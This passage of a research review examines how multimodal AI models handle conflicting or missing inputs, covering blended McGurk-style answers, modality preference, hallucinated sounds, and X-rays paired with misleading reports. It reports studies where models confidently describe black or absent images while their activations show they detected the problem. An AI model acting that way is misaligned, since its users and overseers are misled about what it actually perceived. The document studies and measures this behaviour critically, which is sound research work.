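Most of the conflicts so far offered two answers, one for each source, but people sometimes give a third. In 1976 the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald reported that people who hear "ba" while watching lips say "ga" often hear "da", which matches neither the voice nor the lips. If models also do this, their answers can come from a blend of sources as well as from a single one.

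A blend like this is easy to explain. The lips close for "b" but stay open for "d" and "g", so a video of open lips nearly rules out "ba" but hardly separates "da" from "ga". Suppose the sound and the lips fit the three syllables like this:

| | "ba" | "da" | "ga" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the sound | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Fit with the lips | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Product | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.030 |

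With no prior preference, "da" gets a probability of 73%, although it is only the second most likely answer from the sound alone and from the picture alone. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding log-odds, so the additive rule that Barua and colleagues tested can also produce a blend if a third answer fits both sources fairly well.

### Networks that watch lips

Chaabouni, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings*, trained a network on French speech and video of the speakers' mouths. When a "b" sound came with "b" lips, the network's representations separated it from "d" 93.0% of the time. With "g" lips, this fell to 79.6%. Swapping in "p" lips, which look like "b" lips, made almost no difference, so a mismatch alone wasn't enough to cause the drop. But the test involved only "b" and "d", so the representation of the sound may have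 moved toward "d" or just become a less distinct "b".

In *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, Grasse and Tata (2024) used nine sets of three words, such as "mail" (heard), "deal" (seen) and "nail" (fused). They compared each network's representation of a mismatched clip with its representations of the three words spoken normally, and checked which word's were most similar.

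Networks trained on noisy speech gave more fused answers, and more answers that matched the lips, than the same networks trained on clean speech. This makes sense, because lip movements are more useful when the sound is often unreliable. Grasse and Tata raised the training noise in steps in their own network. Both kinds of answer became more common until the noise was 5 decibels louder than the speech. At 10 and 15 decibels louder, the network always gave the heard word, and Grasse and Tata don't know why.

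The 14 people who took the same test chose the fused word more often than the networks did. But they chose it 74.4% of the time even when they heard the recording with a blank screen, so their answers are poor evidence of blending. In four of the nine sets, the "fused" word only joins the seen consonant to the heard ending, as in "vat" from a heard "bat" and a seen "vet". "Nail" is a better example of a blend, because neither "mail" nor "deal" contains an "n".

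*Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, January 2026) compared AV-HuBERT, a network that recognises speech from sound and lip movements, with 44 people. The network received 25 clips that paired a spoken "ba" with lips forming "ga". Each person saw one clip, so that they couldn't learn from repetition.

| Answer | AV-HuBERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| "da" (fused) | 68.0% | 47.7% |
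| "ba" (heard) | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| "ga" (seen) | 0% | 13.6% |
| "pa" (neither) | 0% | 6.8% |

AV-HuBERT answered "ba" on 24 of 25 clips where the lips matched the sound, so "da" wasn't its default answer. Portillo López concludes that when the lips are misleading, the network still reports the spoken syllable about as often as people do, but it more often combines sound and lips into a third syllable, and its answers lack the variability of human ones.

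The samples are too small to establish much of this. A gap as large as the one between 68.0% and 47.7% would arise by chance about one time in ten, and a single clip changes the network's figures by 4 points. Comparing variability is also unfair, because the data come from 44 people but only one network, and several separately trained networks might differ too.

The network gave "da" an average probability of 82% on the mismatched clips, so someone who saw only its output would have little reason to suspect that the sources disagreed.

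### Three sources, three answers

AV-HuBERT only recognises speech, whereas omni-modal models can answer questions about text, pictures and sound together. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten omni-modal models in *Beyond Text-Dominance*. They started with examples in which a picture, a recording and a written label all represented the same thing, and sorted these examples into six categories, including animals, vehicles and musical instruments.

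For each three-way conflict, Yan and colleagues took the picture, the recording and the text from three different categories. A model might receive a photograph of a violin, the sound of a train and the sentence "the bird is squawking". Six categories give 20 possible sets of three, and they made 50 conflicts from each set, for a total of 1,000. For two-way conflicts, they supplied only two of the three modalities. They always asked the model "Which option best describes what this example is mainly about?" and gave it one option for each source, in random order.

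The modality selection rate is the share of conflicts in which the model chooses the option that belongs to modality $m$:

$$\text{MSR}(m)=\frac{\text{conflicts in which the model chooses the option for } m}{\text{all conflicts}}.$$

A model with no preference would score about 33% for each modality in a three-way conflict and 50% in a two-way conflict.

In the three-way conflicts, eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 82% of the time. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text 52% of the time. Every model chose the audio in less than 21% of conflicts, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 in 1%. In the two-way conflicts, all ten models favoured pictures over both text and audio, and text over audio.

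These results don't fit a fixed ranking of modalities. Ming-Lite-Omni follows the picture more often than the text when given only those two, but follows the text slightly more often when also given a recording, which it almost never follows. Under the additive rule, a recording that supports a third answer shouldn't change the balance between the other two. The text's lead with all three inputs is only about 5 points, so the reversal may be partly noise, but Qwen3-Omni shows the same reversal.

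Yan and colleagues present their results as a shift away from the text dominance of earlier models. The test may exaggerate the shift because its texts are single short sentences. Pan and colleagues found that even models without audio favored pictures when the captions were short. The selection rate also doesn't separate a model's preference for one kind of input from its ability to interpret it. Because the model has to choose one of the three labels, the test can't detect whether it blends the inputs.

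To find out where in the network the choice forms, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which modality the model would choose. In the first 30% of layers, the probes were right about 30 to 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Accuracy rose sharply between 40 and 70% of the way through, reaching about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. It fell again near the end.

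### Answers in the model's own words

*Tri-PvP* asked open questions, so a model could blend the conflicting labels in its answer. The picture was either a photograph or a written sentence on a white background, and the audio was either a real recording or a synthetic voice making a claim. The text was always a sentence. The paper presented 2,000 sets of conflicting labels in all four combinations of picture and audio.

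Answers that matched only the picture were the most common in 18 of the 20 pairings of a model with a combination of picture and audio forms, but the form of the evidence had a large effect. With a spoken claim as the audio, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the picture 49.7% of the time when it was a photograph and 12.7% when it was a written sentence. With a photograph as the picture, Gemma 4 followed the audio 0.9% of the time when it was a real recording and 25.4% when it was a spoken claim. So some of the models' low use of audio is specific to sounds other than speech.

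Qwen2.5-Omni also tended to follow whichever source came last before the question. A reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni favoured the picture here, although the standard version had favoured the text in Yan and colleagues' three-way test.

Blends appear to be uncommon. In the two models with published averages over all six input orders, only about 3 to 12% of the answers either named two of the labels or matched none of them. Some of the answers that matched none may have been blends, but the scoring counts them all as hallucinations. The scoring model's instructions give a made-up example with a picture of fireworks, the sound of rain and a text about a train. The answer "thunderstorm" counts as a hallucination, even though it fits both flashes in the sky and the sound of rain, much as "da" fits both the voice and the lips.

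Models also sometimes gave replies that didn't choose between the sources, most often when every source was a statement. Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 60.1% of these conflicts, usually with a reply that it couldn't determine the answer or a question about which source to trust. Gemini 3 Flash did so less often, and those replies usually listed what each source contained.

The probes in *Tri-PvP* predicted which source Qwen2.5-Omni would follow almost as well from the first few layers as from the last, whereas Yan and colleagues found little predictive signal before the middle layers of the same model. This may be because the *Tri-PvP* questions cover four topics, including emotions and animals. If a model follows pictures more often for one topic than another, a probe can predict fairly well just by detecting the topic. Yan and colleagues asked the same question every time, so their estimate of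 where in the model the choice forms is probably more reliable.

### Hearing things that are only visible

A model can also follow one channel when the question is explicitly about another. In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) muted one instrument in videos of several musicians playing together. They told the models that an instrument was muted and asked, for example, whether there was a cello sound. The right answer to all 73 questions was "no". Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 9.59% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.50%.

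Sight probably causes many of these errors, but a model that says "yes" too readily would also score badly. Asking the same questions without the video would separate the two explanations. It may also be hard to tell by ear that one instrument is missing from a group when the others keep playing.

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the picture and sound in 500 videos rather than answer yes-or-no questions. They had swapped the soundtracks of 250 videos and left the other 250 unchanged. Another model scored the descriptions of the sound at 60% for the unchanged videos and 23% for the swapped ones.

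In one swapped video, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child speaking. When asked what it heard, Qwen2.5-Omni described a helicopter whose sound was "clear and distinct", with a child speaking and some music in the background. The child's speech came from the soundtrack, but the model inferred the helicopter's sound only from the picture. That inference is reasonable because helicopters are loud, but it doesn't justify describing the sound as clear.

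Selvakumar and colleagues converted the activations at the recording's positions into words, which often named the real source of the sound, such as a drill or a horse. These words scored 61.4% for mentioning the right sounds in the swapped videos, compared with 23% for the written descriptions. The comparison favours the activations because a long list of words has more chances to include the right one, but the list sometimes included the right sound when the description left it out.

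Stopping the answer from attending to the video in the last layers raised the scores for describing the swapped sounds by about half. The researchers conclude that vision suppresses the audio. But as with the misleading transcripts, the same result would appear if the model simply gave the picture more weight than the sound.

Selvakumar and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that receives only the video. About 85% of the tokens Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds were among Qwen2.5-VL's top three predictions. They infer that the audio contributed little. This inference is too strong, because Qwen2.5-VL also received the words already written, and "speaking" is easy to predict after "a child". Half of the videos also had their real soundtracks, which anyone could partly guess from the picture.

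Sound can also make a model report something that isn't visible. AVHBench, a set of questions about videos, tests for this error and for reports of sounds that aren't there. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is about equally accurate on questions about sounds that the video might wrongly suggest (75.7%) and sights that the audio might wrongly suggest (76.9%). But baseline scores reported by Yan and colleagues imply that, when the right answer was "no", the model wrongly said "yes" to about 50% of the questions about sounds and only 15% of those about sights. This model therefore seems to report absent sounds much more often than absent sights. The overall accuracies don't show this difference because they also include questions about things that are really there.

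Yan and colleagues used their probes to detect these errors. Their warning score was the probability that the probe from the best-performing layer gave to the misleading modality. Given one hallucinated answer and one correct answer, the hallucinated one had the higher score 72 to 89% of the time on AVHBench, depending on the model and the type of question. On POPE, whose questions are about which objects are in a picture, the average was 94%.

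This result is useful because the probes were not trained on these benchmarks. However, only about 2% of Qwen2.5-Omni's POPE answers in this test were hallucinations, so even a good ranking would produce many false alarms. A heading in the paper states that modality preference causes the hallucinations, but the evidence is a correlation. The right answer was always "no", so the probe may partly detect that the model is about to say "yes". The model's own probability of "yes" would be a harder baseline for the warning score to beat than the two in the paper, a random score and a probe in the first layer.

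### Correcting the answer as the model writes it

Training can reduce false hearing. Ye and colleagues gave a separate audio model the right answers and had it explain what in the sound supported them. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-Omni-3B when its reasoning about the sound was similar to those explanations. Its accuracy on questions about musical performances rose from 54.95% to 79.46%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.41%, so the rewards account for about 9 points of the gain.

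Other methods leave the model unchanged but run it several times with different inputs and combine the scores it gives to each possible next token. *AVCD* (2025) uses the model's attention to find the less dominant modalities, masks them, and adjusts the answer according to what changes. *MAD* (2026) first prompts the model to identify whether the question needs the audio, the video or both, then weights the runs accordingly. In one example, a hammer is visible but silent. The model answers that it can hear the hammer without MAD, but correctly answers "no" when MAD is used.

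Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAD*, add a check for conflict. Their method, conflict-aware decoding, runs the model with the audio, with the video, with both and with neither. It then calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $C$, measures how much the audio-only and video-only predictions differ from each other and how far the joint prediction departs from a mixture of the two. The second, $B$, measures how strongly the separate answers justify overruling the joint one. If $C$ is at least 0.05, the method takes an amount of weight

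$$\delta=\lambda\,C\,B\,w$$

from the joint run and gives it to the single-channel runs, where $w$ is the joint run's original weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

To calculate $B$, the method rates the reliability of each single-channel answer by multiplying the channel's relevance to the question by the gap between its two most probable answers. Suppose the audio alone gives "no" with a reliability of 0.72, the video alone gives "yes" with 0.24, and the joint run gives "yes". Then $B$ is 0.72 − 0.24 = 0.48, and the method shifts weight away from the joint run. If the joint run had given "no", $B$ would be zero and the weights would stay the same.

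The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with each method on AVHBench and on CMM, which tests whether models rely too heavily on one modality.

| Method | CMM | AVHBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| AVCD | 68.5% | 76.1% |
| MAD | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| Conflict-aware decoding | 85.0% | 84.1% |

Conflict-aware decoding improves on ordinary decoding by 14.1 and 8.0 points, but MAD alone accounts for more than half of each gain. The conflict check matters least for questions that are clearly about one channel, because $C$ shrinks toward zero when the model rates only the audio or only the video as relevant, and most of the effect then comes from MAD's weights.

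Combining the channels sometimes corrects errors. On CMM, the joint answer was right 8.7% of the time when both single-channel answers were wrong, and wrong 4.5% of the time when both were right. But if the joint run gives an answer that neither channel gave alone, the method sets $B$ to the higher of the two reliabilities and moves weight away from that answer. This precaution is sensible when a model has to choose between fixed options, but it would also penalise the answer "da".

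*Tri-PvP* tested a simpler correction on Gemma 4, contrasting the full input with the audio alone. When every source was a statement, the share of answers that followed the picture fell from 74.9% to 38.8%, and the share that didn't commit to a source rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. But the model followed the text more often in all four combinations, by up to 13.5 points, and audio remained the source it followed least.

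### Blended answers and a single scene

If a model answers "violin" when the picture shows a violin, it may have weighed the sound and the text or ignored them. An answer of "da" is more informative when the sound alone would have led to "ba" and the lips alone to "ga", because both must have influenced that one answer. The model can't just have been switching between sources from one question to the next, as several models did when Xie and Alanwar asked them to read positions on a line.

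But a blend doesn't prove that the model represents a scene. Multiplying the two rows in the first table produces "da" without any representation of a speaker, and AV-HuBERT can blend syllables though its only task is to recognise speech. Answers to related questions would be better evidence, as with the blue car.

Blending is also only appropriate when both sources come from the same event. Some psychologists think that people first judge whether a voice and lips belong together, and combine them only if they seem to. A model doesn't have to reconcile a helicopter on screen with a child's voice, because the child could be standing behind the camera. A good representation of that scene would contain both, so the model should report a visible helicopter and an audible child.

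*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) comes closer to this with a test that has separate questions about the video and the audio of the same mismatched clip. Both open and closed models did poorly, although further training helped. But a model could pass by using the right channel for each question, without combining the two. A harder question would be whether the person speaking in the helicopter video is visible. To answer it, a model would have to combine the sound of a child speaking with a picture that shows no child.

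## Questions about an image that is blank or missing

A model asked how many people are in a completely black picture should point out the problem. If it gives a number anyway, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to register that the picture was black, or registered it and answered regardless.

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) designed three tests to separate these possibilities. They asked nine open models 1,000 questions each about everyday photographs, then repeated every question with a black image of the same size in place of the photograph.

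### Three tests with a black picture

The first test is whether the black picture makes statements such as "The image is completely black" more likely. For each statement $a$ on a short list, Hong and Quan calculated $S(a)$, the average log-probability that the model gives to the statement's tokens. The score, called latent anomaly detection (LAD), is the largest increase:

$$\text{LAD}=\max_a\left[S(a\mid\text{black})-S(a\mid\text{real})\right].$$

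A pair passes if its score is above 1.5, which means the probability per token rises by a factor of about 4.5 or more. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 gives a score of $\ln 5$, or 1.61, and makes a six-token statement more than 15,000 times as likely.

The second test is whether the picture affects the answer. At each token of the answer, Hong and Quan compared the model's probabilities with the real picture and with the black one:

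$$D=\sum_y P_{\text{real}}(y)\ln\frac{P_{\text{real}}(y)}{P_{\text{black}}(y)}.$$

A pair passes if $D$, averaged over the 30% of tokens where it is largest, is above 1. If a one-word answer goes from 90% "yes" to 90% "no", $D$ is 1.76 and the pair passes. If it goes from 90% "yes" to an even split, $D$ is only 0.37 and the pair fails, although the picture clearly affected the answer.

In the last test, the model wrote about the black picture, and another language model judged whether it had answered or refused each time. The three results place each pair in one of four categories.

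| Category | "The image is black" becomes likelier | Answer probabilities change | Reply to the black picture | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

"Sycophancy" normally means telling people what they want to hear, but nobody pressured these models. Hong and Quan suggest "visual akrasia", meaning acting against one's own better evidence, as an equally good name. They also call the pattern a split belief, which is a further interpretation.

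The shares depend on the cut-offs. Raising the cut-off for the second test from 0.5 to 2 lowers the share labelled visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%. The category names can also mislead, since the model refused in 505 of the 1,672 pairs labelled as language shortcuts. The models gave an answer about the black picture in about 47% of all pairs, which is a simpler figure that needs no cut-offs.

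The label "perceptual blindness" is doubtful too. Hong and Quan trained linear probes to tell black images from real ones, and the probes were at least 99% accurate in every model, including Molmo2-4B, which accounts for 86% of the pairs in this category. The information had reached Molmo2-4B's language model but didn't make the statements about a black image much more likely. The probes show little more than that the information was present, because a black rectangle is very easy to tell from a photograph.

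Two people who didn't know the categories also read a sample of the replies. They agreed on 25 cases of visual sycophancy. In 20 of these, the reply answered the question directly and gave no sign that anything was wrong with the picture.

### A test that mistook refusals for sycophancy

Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9% and refusal at zero. They used a different final test, which compared the likelihood of the model's own reply, $r$, with that of the refusal statement $a$ that had gained most from the black picture:

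$$\text{CS}=S(r\mid\text{black})-S(a\mid\text{black}).$$

Hong and Quan took a positive competition score to mean that the model preferred an invented answer to a refusal. But the models chose the most probable token at each step, so their own replies were almost certain to score higher than a sentence someone else had written. Suppose a model replies "The picture you sent is entirely black" with an average log-probability of −0.3, and assigns −2.2 to "The image is not visible". The score is 1.9, so the reply counts as sycophancy under the old test, although both sentences are refusals.

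The score was positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that passed the first two tests, and 4,299 of those replies were refusals. The table shows how the correction affected seven of the nine models (all figures are percentages).

| Model | Sycophancy by the old test | Sycophancy after the correction | Refusal | Language shortcut | Perceptual blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 32.0 | 31.9 | 0.1 | 25.2 | 42.8 |
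| Pixtral-12B | 79.9 | 71.8 | 8.1 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 78.8 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.4 | 25.5 | 46.9 | 27.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.3 | 40.1 | 55.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.6 | 3.9 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 98.9 | 0.9 | 98.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

On the old test, the model that refused most often looked the most sycophantic. Accuracy and sycophancy also had a positive rank correlation (+0.60), which became negative (−0.65) after the correction.

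The error probably affected a training experiment as well. To reduce sycophancy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Hong and Quan trained it to prefer its replies to real pictures over its replies to black ones, using cases that the old test had labelled as sycophancy. The model answered questions about 45.8% of black pictures before the training and 99.7% afterwards. Hong and Quan suggest that it memorised the preferred text. A simpler explanation is that the training taught it not to refuse, since about 65% of the replies it learned to avoid were refusals if the training cases resembled the test cases.

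The probability a model gives a sentence depends on the wording as well as the meaning. A model can be nearly certain that a picture is black and still give a low probability to any particular sentence that says so. Comparing the probabilities of two different sentences therefore mixes up their content with their wording, and this problem is worst when the model wrote one of them. Barua and colleagues encountered a milder form of it with "no" and "No" in Gemma 3.

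LAD is safer because it compares the likelihood of the same statement under two pictures, which cancels most of the effect of wording. The result still depends on which statements are on the list. In the three models that Hong and Quan checked, statements about the picture mostly gave the same labels as the full list, but "I cannot determine the answer from this image" and similar sentences matched only 4 to 29% of the full list's labels. LAD also measures only relative increases, so a statement can become thousands of times likelier and still be very unlikely. Anyone who measures hidden beliefs by likelihood should first test the method on cases where the answer is known, since a few explicit refusals would have revealed the mistake here.

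### Larger models and newer ones

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often. This is true of Llama-3.2 but not of Qwen2.5-VL. Llama-3.2 answered questions about 45.8% of the black pictures at 11 billion parameters and 76.4% at 90 billion. For Qwen2.5-VL, that share fell from 45.8% at 7 billion to 40.4% at 72 billion, although visual sycophancy rose from 25.5% to 40.1%. Sycophancy rose because the larger model's answers depended more on the picture, so many of its invented answers no longer counted as language shortcuts.

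Even the rise in sycophancy disappears when random noise replaces the black picture. The 7B model's share was 46.2% and the 72B model's was 6.9%. The larger Qwen models also did better on other questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models with pictures that were black or unrelated to the question. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45.0% at 7B to 38.6% at 32B and 28.1% at 72B.

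The change between generations is much larger. Qwen3-VL answered questions about only 4.7% of the black pictures at 8B and 1.1% at 32B. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of its training caused the drop, but they can't separate those from everything else that changed. The 32B model did worse with unrelated photographs, claiming in 14.3% of cases to see things that the question implied but the photograph didn't contain.

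### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

A picture can also be missing, for example because an upload failed. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to AI models without any pictures. GPT-5 identified a non-existent tissue sample as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the same sample as heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asadi and colleagues call a reply a mirage if it describes a picture that isn't there and expresses no doubt.

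All the leading models tested responded as if the missing picture were there more than 60% of the time on average. Telling them to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models. The same models detected the missing picture more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through an API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed most of this difference.

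The models also got many questions right without pictures. The table shows accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, first without the pictures and then with them. Guessing would score 20 to 25%.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
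| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

Asadi and colleagues report that every model's score without pictures was higher than the number of points it gained when pictures were added. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's results here don't fit that pattern, although they may come from a separate run. On microscopy, for example, it scored 32.1% without pictures and gained 36.7 points with them. Still, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model used the pictures.

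They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. This discredits the test, but it doesn't show that the leading models relied on the same regularities.

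One remedy is to remove every question that any of the compared models can answer without the picture. Doing this with the three models in the table left about a quarter of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is worse than guessing, which makes sense because GPT-5.1 had got every remaining question wrong without the picture. It scores badly if it gives the same answers with the picture, as models often do when a picture contradicts their expectations.

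The rule also removes questions that a model got right by luck. When Ahmed and colleagues applied it with five models, it removed 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but it would have removed 70% if all five models had guessed at random. It removed only 17.5% of the open questions, excluding those with a yes-or-no answer, because luck hardly matters there.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests. They infer that a model works differently when it behaves as if it has a picture, perhaps drawing on patterns it doesn't use when asked to guess. If so, a mirage is more than a guess presented as an observation. But they tested only one model this way, and the request to guess may instead have made it less thorough.

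### Looking for mirages in the activations

A model that invents details when it has no picture might also ignore a picture it does have, and its answer wouldn't show it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from activations in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

To identify answers that had neglected the picture, they first labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the picture. This label is only a proxy, because a model may use a picture properly and still arrive at the answer it would have guessed without it.

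To stop the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the wording changed the label. Linear probes trained on these matched pairs, using the activations between layers, were 65 to 75% accurate for Ovis and 57 to 72% for Qwen, depending on the test. A simple classifier that used only the words scored 58 to 67% for Ovis and 45 to 59% for Qwen. The probes did better on every test, but on the medical questions the difference for Ovis was only 68.0% to 66.7%. When the training data wasn't matched, the word classifier often beat the linear probes.

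A probe trained on the difference between the activations with and without the picture reached up to 97%. The labels already depend on how similar the two replies are, which makes this figure less impressive. Two nearly identical replies tend to have more similar activations than an answer and a refusal do, so the probe may only be detecting that similarity.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two types of mirage. In one, the model forms something like a false image internally, and in the other it answers from the text alone. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on radiology questions, whose wording gives few clues to the answer. They present the distinction as a hypothesis, and they didn't intervene in the activations to test it.

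Qwen3-VL-32B almost always refused when Hong and Quan gave it a black picture, but it produced enough mirage-like answers to medical and academic questions to train these probes.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to how models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the right answer $A$ from a question $Q$ and a picture $V$. The best possible model that ignores the picture does worse than the best that uses it by

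$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V),$$

the amount by which the picture reduces uncertainty about the answer. If the question alone leaves a 90–10 split between two answers and the picture settles it, the cost of ignoring the picture is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. This shows that ignoring pictures can be cheap, but not that models do it. The other half of the argument is more convincing. Ordinary training data contains no blank or mismatched pictures, so nothing in training teaches a model what to do with them.

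They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples. The correct response to a blank or wrong picture was to decline. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of mirages, and the last gives the percentage of valid questions the model declined.

| Training examples | Blank picture | Wrong picture, same field | Wrong picture, other field | Valid questions declined |
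|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Valid pictures only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid and both types of wrong picture | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model answer almost everything. Adding blank pictures to the training data eliminated mirages about blank pictures, but the model still accepted nearly every picture that didn't fit the question. So a model can learn to decline blank pictures without learning to check whether a picture fits the question, and a perfect score on blank pictures is weak evidence of good judgement. This may apply to Qwen3-VL.

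The full method reduced mirages in all ten base models. The share of valid questions that models declined varied a lot between training runs, and was 44.3% for one version of InternVL3.

### Which models decline

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models with matching, unrelated and black pictures. With a basic prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt for about 76% of the unrelated and black pictures, Kimi-K3 for 92% and GPT-5.4 for 97%. These figures count a reply as a failure even if it accurately described an unrelated picture. Only a third of these pictures were black, so even if GPT-5.4 expressed doubt only about black ones, it still answered without doubt for at least 90% of them. The same calculation gives a minimum of 29% for Claude Opus 4.8.

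The models did much better when prompted to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank. Claude Opus 4.8 then accepted about 15% of the unsuitable pictures, Kimi-K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. The models could usually recognise an unsuitable picture, but rarely mentioned the problem unless the prompt raised the possibility.

Whether a model declines also depends on the question. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 4,751 questions with the pictures removed. On average, the models explicitly declined 49% of questions about text in everyday scenes and 43% of those about documents, but almost none of the multiple-choice questions about microscopy. Models seem more likely to answer when they are given a list of options. GPT-5.5 is hard to judge from this test because it returned nothing 79% of the time.

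Of the models in these studies, only Qwen3-VL declined nearly every question about a black picture without special prompting or training. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

A separate program can also check the picture before the model answers. Miah and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its question, and this check let through only about 10% of the unsuitable pictures. It was least useful for chest X-rays, where the score was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from someone else's.

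## Disagreeing scans, reports and documents: what an overseer can check

Suppose an AI system receives a clear chest X-ray together with a report that describes pneumonia. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use this case to illustrate the danger of trusting text too much, since the patient could get treatment for a disease they don't have. The report could belong to another patient or date from an earlier illness, but the system could also have missed something in the X-ray. A person overseeing the system usually doesn't know which source is right, so the system would help most by pointing out that they disagree.

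### Chest X-rays with another patient's report

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half with one of five abnormalities. The models received each X-ray with text from the patient's record and had to classify the X-ray as normal or abnormal. To create conflicts, the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. They counted the answer that matched the X-ray as correct.

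| Model | X-ray and own text | Text only | X-ray only | X-ray and wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78% | 78% | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5 followed the wrong text 82% of the time, almost exactly as often as it answered correctly from text alone. The X-ray seems to have made very little difference.

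Restrepo and colleagues also kept the text and replaced the X-ray, and accuracy hardly changed (82% for GPT-5). They treat this as further evidence that text matters more, but it is the same conflict with the scoring reversed. Both tests pair an X-ray with a record that has the opposite label, and the second counts the answer that matches the text as correct. The two scores add up to about 100%, as expected with yes-or-no answers.

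Following the text isn't necessarily a mistake here. A reasoner who knew only the two accuracies, 83% for the text and 67% for the image, should side with the text. Reporting the disagreement would still be better, but the models had to answer yes or no. Telling them to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference.

The stronger models didn't follow just any text. When the researchers added five older reports, most of them about other parts of the body, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while Janus-Pro's fell from 70% to as low as 53%.

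*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) gave ten models a harder task, with 12 possible answers. For each of 240 X-rays, a radiologist confirmed what it showed and chose a plausible wrong finding. The radiologist then rewrote the stated reason for the scan, an earlier report or a preliminary note to suggest the wrong finding. Other versions included another patient's earlier X-ray or an arrow pointing to the wrong place. Each type of material also had a reliable version, such as the patient's own earlier report.

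The table covers only X-rays that a model had identified correctly without any added material. The first two columns of figures show how often models switched to a wrong answer once material was added. The last column shows how many of the switches after misleading material were to the finding it suggested.

| Added material | Switched, reliable version | Switched, misleading version | Switches to the suggested finding |
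|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

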